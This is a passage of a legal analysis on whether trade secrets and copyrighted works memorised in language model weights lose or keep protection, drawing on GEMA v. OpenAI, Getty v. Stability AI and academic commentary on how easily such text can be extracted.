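A Bloomberg Government article argues that secrecy is lost when information enters a system designed to retain and reuse it, but neither of the two cases it relies on establishes this. In *Waymo v. Uber*, a dispute over self-driving car designs, it says the court found irreparable harm because the designs might already have influenced Uber's engineering. Such a finding helps an owner obtain an order against the company that has the information, so it is hard to read as a ruling that the owner has lost the secret. In the other case, the Federal Trade Commission ordered Everalbum to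 delete improperly obtained biometric data and the models trained on it. That order supports deleting models as a remedy, but it did not concern trade secrets.

A narrower version of the argument is more convincing. *Verbatim Recall In LLMs* (Tishler, 2026), a lawyer's response to the study in which fine-tuning revived text from books, warns companies against relying on vendors' assurances that models don't store data. A false assurance is weak evidence that a company took reasonable measures to protect its secrets. The same reasoning applies to a company that trains its own model. The laboratory limits its folder of unreleased results to 40 people, but if it trained a model on that folder and gave the model to all 5,000 employees, it would undermine its claim to have restricted access.

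The owner can reply that information is not generally known merely because someone could extract it. A secret that can be extracted only with thousands of attempts and the exact opening words of an internal file remains unknown to almost everyone. This reply is strong for a source file that only a thief with the weights could recover, but weak for the finding, which appears in 15% of answers to an ordinary question. If the public had access to that model, competitors could learn the finding without knowing it was secret. However difficult extraction is, the legal test also requires the owner to have taken reasonable measures to protect the secret.

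Training alone therefore seems a poor reason to treat a secret as lost, provided that access to the model is as narrow as access to the data. Selling access to a model without testing it is much riskier. Publishing the weights is riskier still, since the owner can no longer control any attempts to extract the secret. Bloomberg Government, Tishler and Venable cite no ruling on whether a secret memorised in a language model's weights keeps its legal protection. Courts have addressed related questions. Venable reports that wide disclosure can end protection entirely, and that courts increasingly require owners to identify their secrets with reasonable specificity.

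How a company responds can affect a later legal case. Restrictions imposed promptly, saved logs and a dated inventory help to show that the company took reasonable measures, and the inventory lets it identify the specific finding that leaked instead of claiming that "our research" did. Tishler also raises the opposite problem, that a company fine-tuning a commercial model might cause the model to output another company's confidential text. Its staff should then preserve the evidence and stop using the text, because adding the text to their own code would spread the secret further.

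### Whether the weights are legally a copy

Copyright matters most when the internal data includes work that other people own, such as licensed software or customers' documents. Filtering the model's outputs may be enough if the law treats only outputs as copies, but if the weights also count as a copy, the company may have to remove the work from them or stop using the model. In November 2025, two courts reached opposite conclusions on whether weights are a copy, in cases about public material rather than internal data.

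In the German case, the music rights society GEMA sued OpenAI over song lyrics. According to Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI*, the court held on 11 November that memorising the lyrics in the model and delivering them to users were both acts of reproduction. The European exception for text and data mining, which permits some copying for automated analysis, covered the preparation of training data but not this memorisation. The law firm Hogan Lovells reports that the court thought it irrelevant that the model stored the lyrics as probability values. The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them on infrastructure in Germany. A filter might not satisfy such an order, because the lyrics would still be stored.

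In the British case, the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI over the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its claims about outputs, and dropped its claims about training for lack of evidence that any took place in the UK, according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd*. This left only the question of whether Stability had imported or dealt in an article that was an infringing copy. The High Court ruled on 4 November that "the model weights are not themselves an infringing copy" and do not store one (quoted in Wiggin, 2025).

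The two rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest. Mondaq's *German and UK courts diverge on whether AI models infringe copyright* explains that GEMA showed that simple prompts repeatedly produced the lyrics, that the British court had markedly different evidence on prompting, and that the two countries define reproduction differently. The British ruling is therefore weak support for a company whose model outputs a memorised document when prompted.

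Neither ruling is final. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reported that Getty took its case to the Court of Appeal in 2026. *KI-Urteil* (2026), from the German music site laut.de, reported on 31 July that OpenAI's case was also under appeal and that GEMA had won a second Munich ruling, not yet final, against the music generator Suno. According to Conventus Law, the court in the Suno case did not require an exact copy and considered what the model had taken from a song rather than how much.

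The European Union's highest court may not settle the matter soon. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), on a case about Google's Gemini, Szpunar called the questions about training hypothetical and some of his views on them provisional. According to the court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (CJEU, 2026), he advised the court to reject those questions as inadmissible, partly because nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on the claimant's articles. An Advocate General's opinion does not bind the court.

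US courts have not decided whether a model's weights count as a copy of a work the model has memorised. Lemley and Cooper predict that courts will ask how easily someone can extract the work. They think Llama 3.1 70B probably does contain a copy of the first *Harry Potter* book, because a short opening prompt makes it produce nearly the whole text every time. They think it probably contains no copy of the novel *Sandman Slim*, because thousands of attempts failed to extract it. When a work takes thousands of varied attempts to extract, they lean towards saying there is no copy, because they think the text comes into being only when the model generates it. The answer for a particular work can change, since a better search method may reliably find a passage that random sampling produces once in 1,000 attempts. Both call their conclusion tentative, and Lemley has represented AI companies in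 some of the cases they discuss.

If a court found a copy of the work in the weights, copying the model would also copy the work, which would affect publishers of open weights most. A court could order the model destroyed, and claimants have already asked for this. The company might still argue that the copy is fair use, or that good safeguards make it too inaccessible to count as a copy under the law. Lemley and Cooper say the second argument would extend existing law.

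Suppose a rival released a model containing a company's internal code, and the copyright test depended on how easily the code could be extracted. Evidence that anyone can easily extract it would support the company's claim that the weights infringe copyright, but weaken its claim that the code is still a trade secret.
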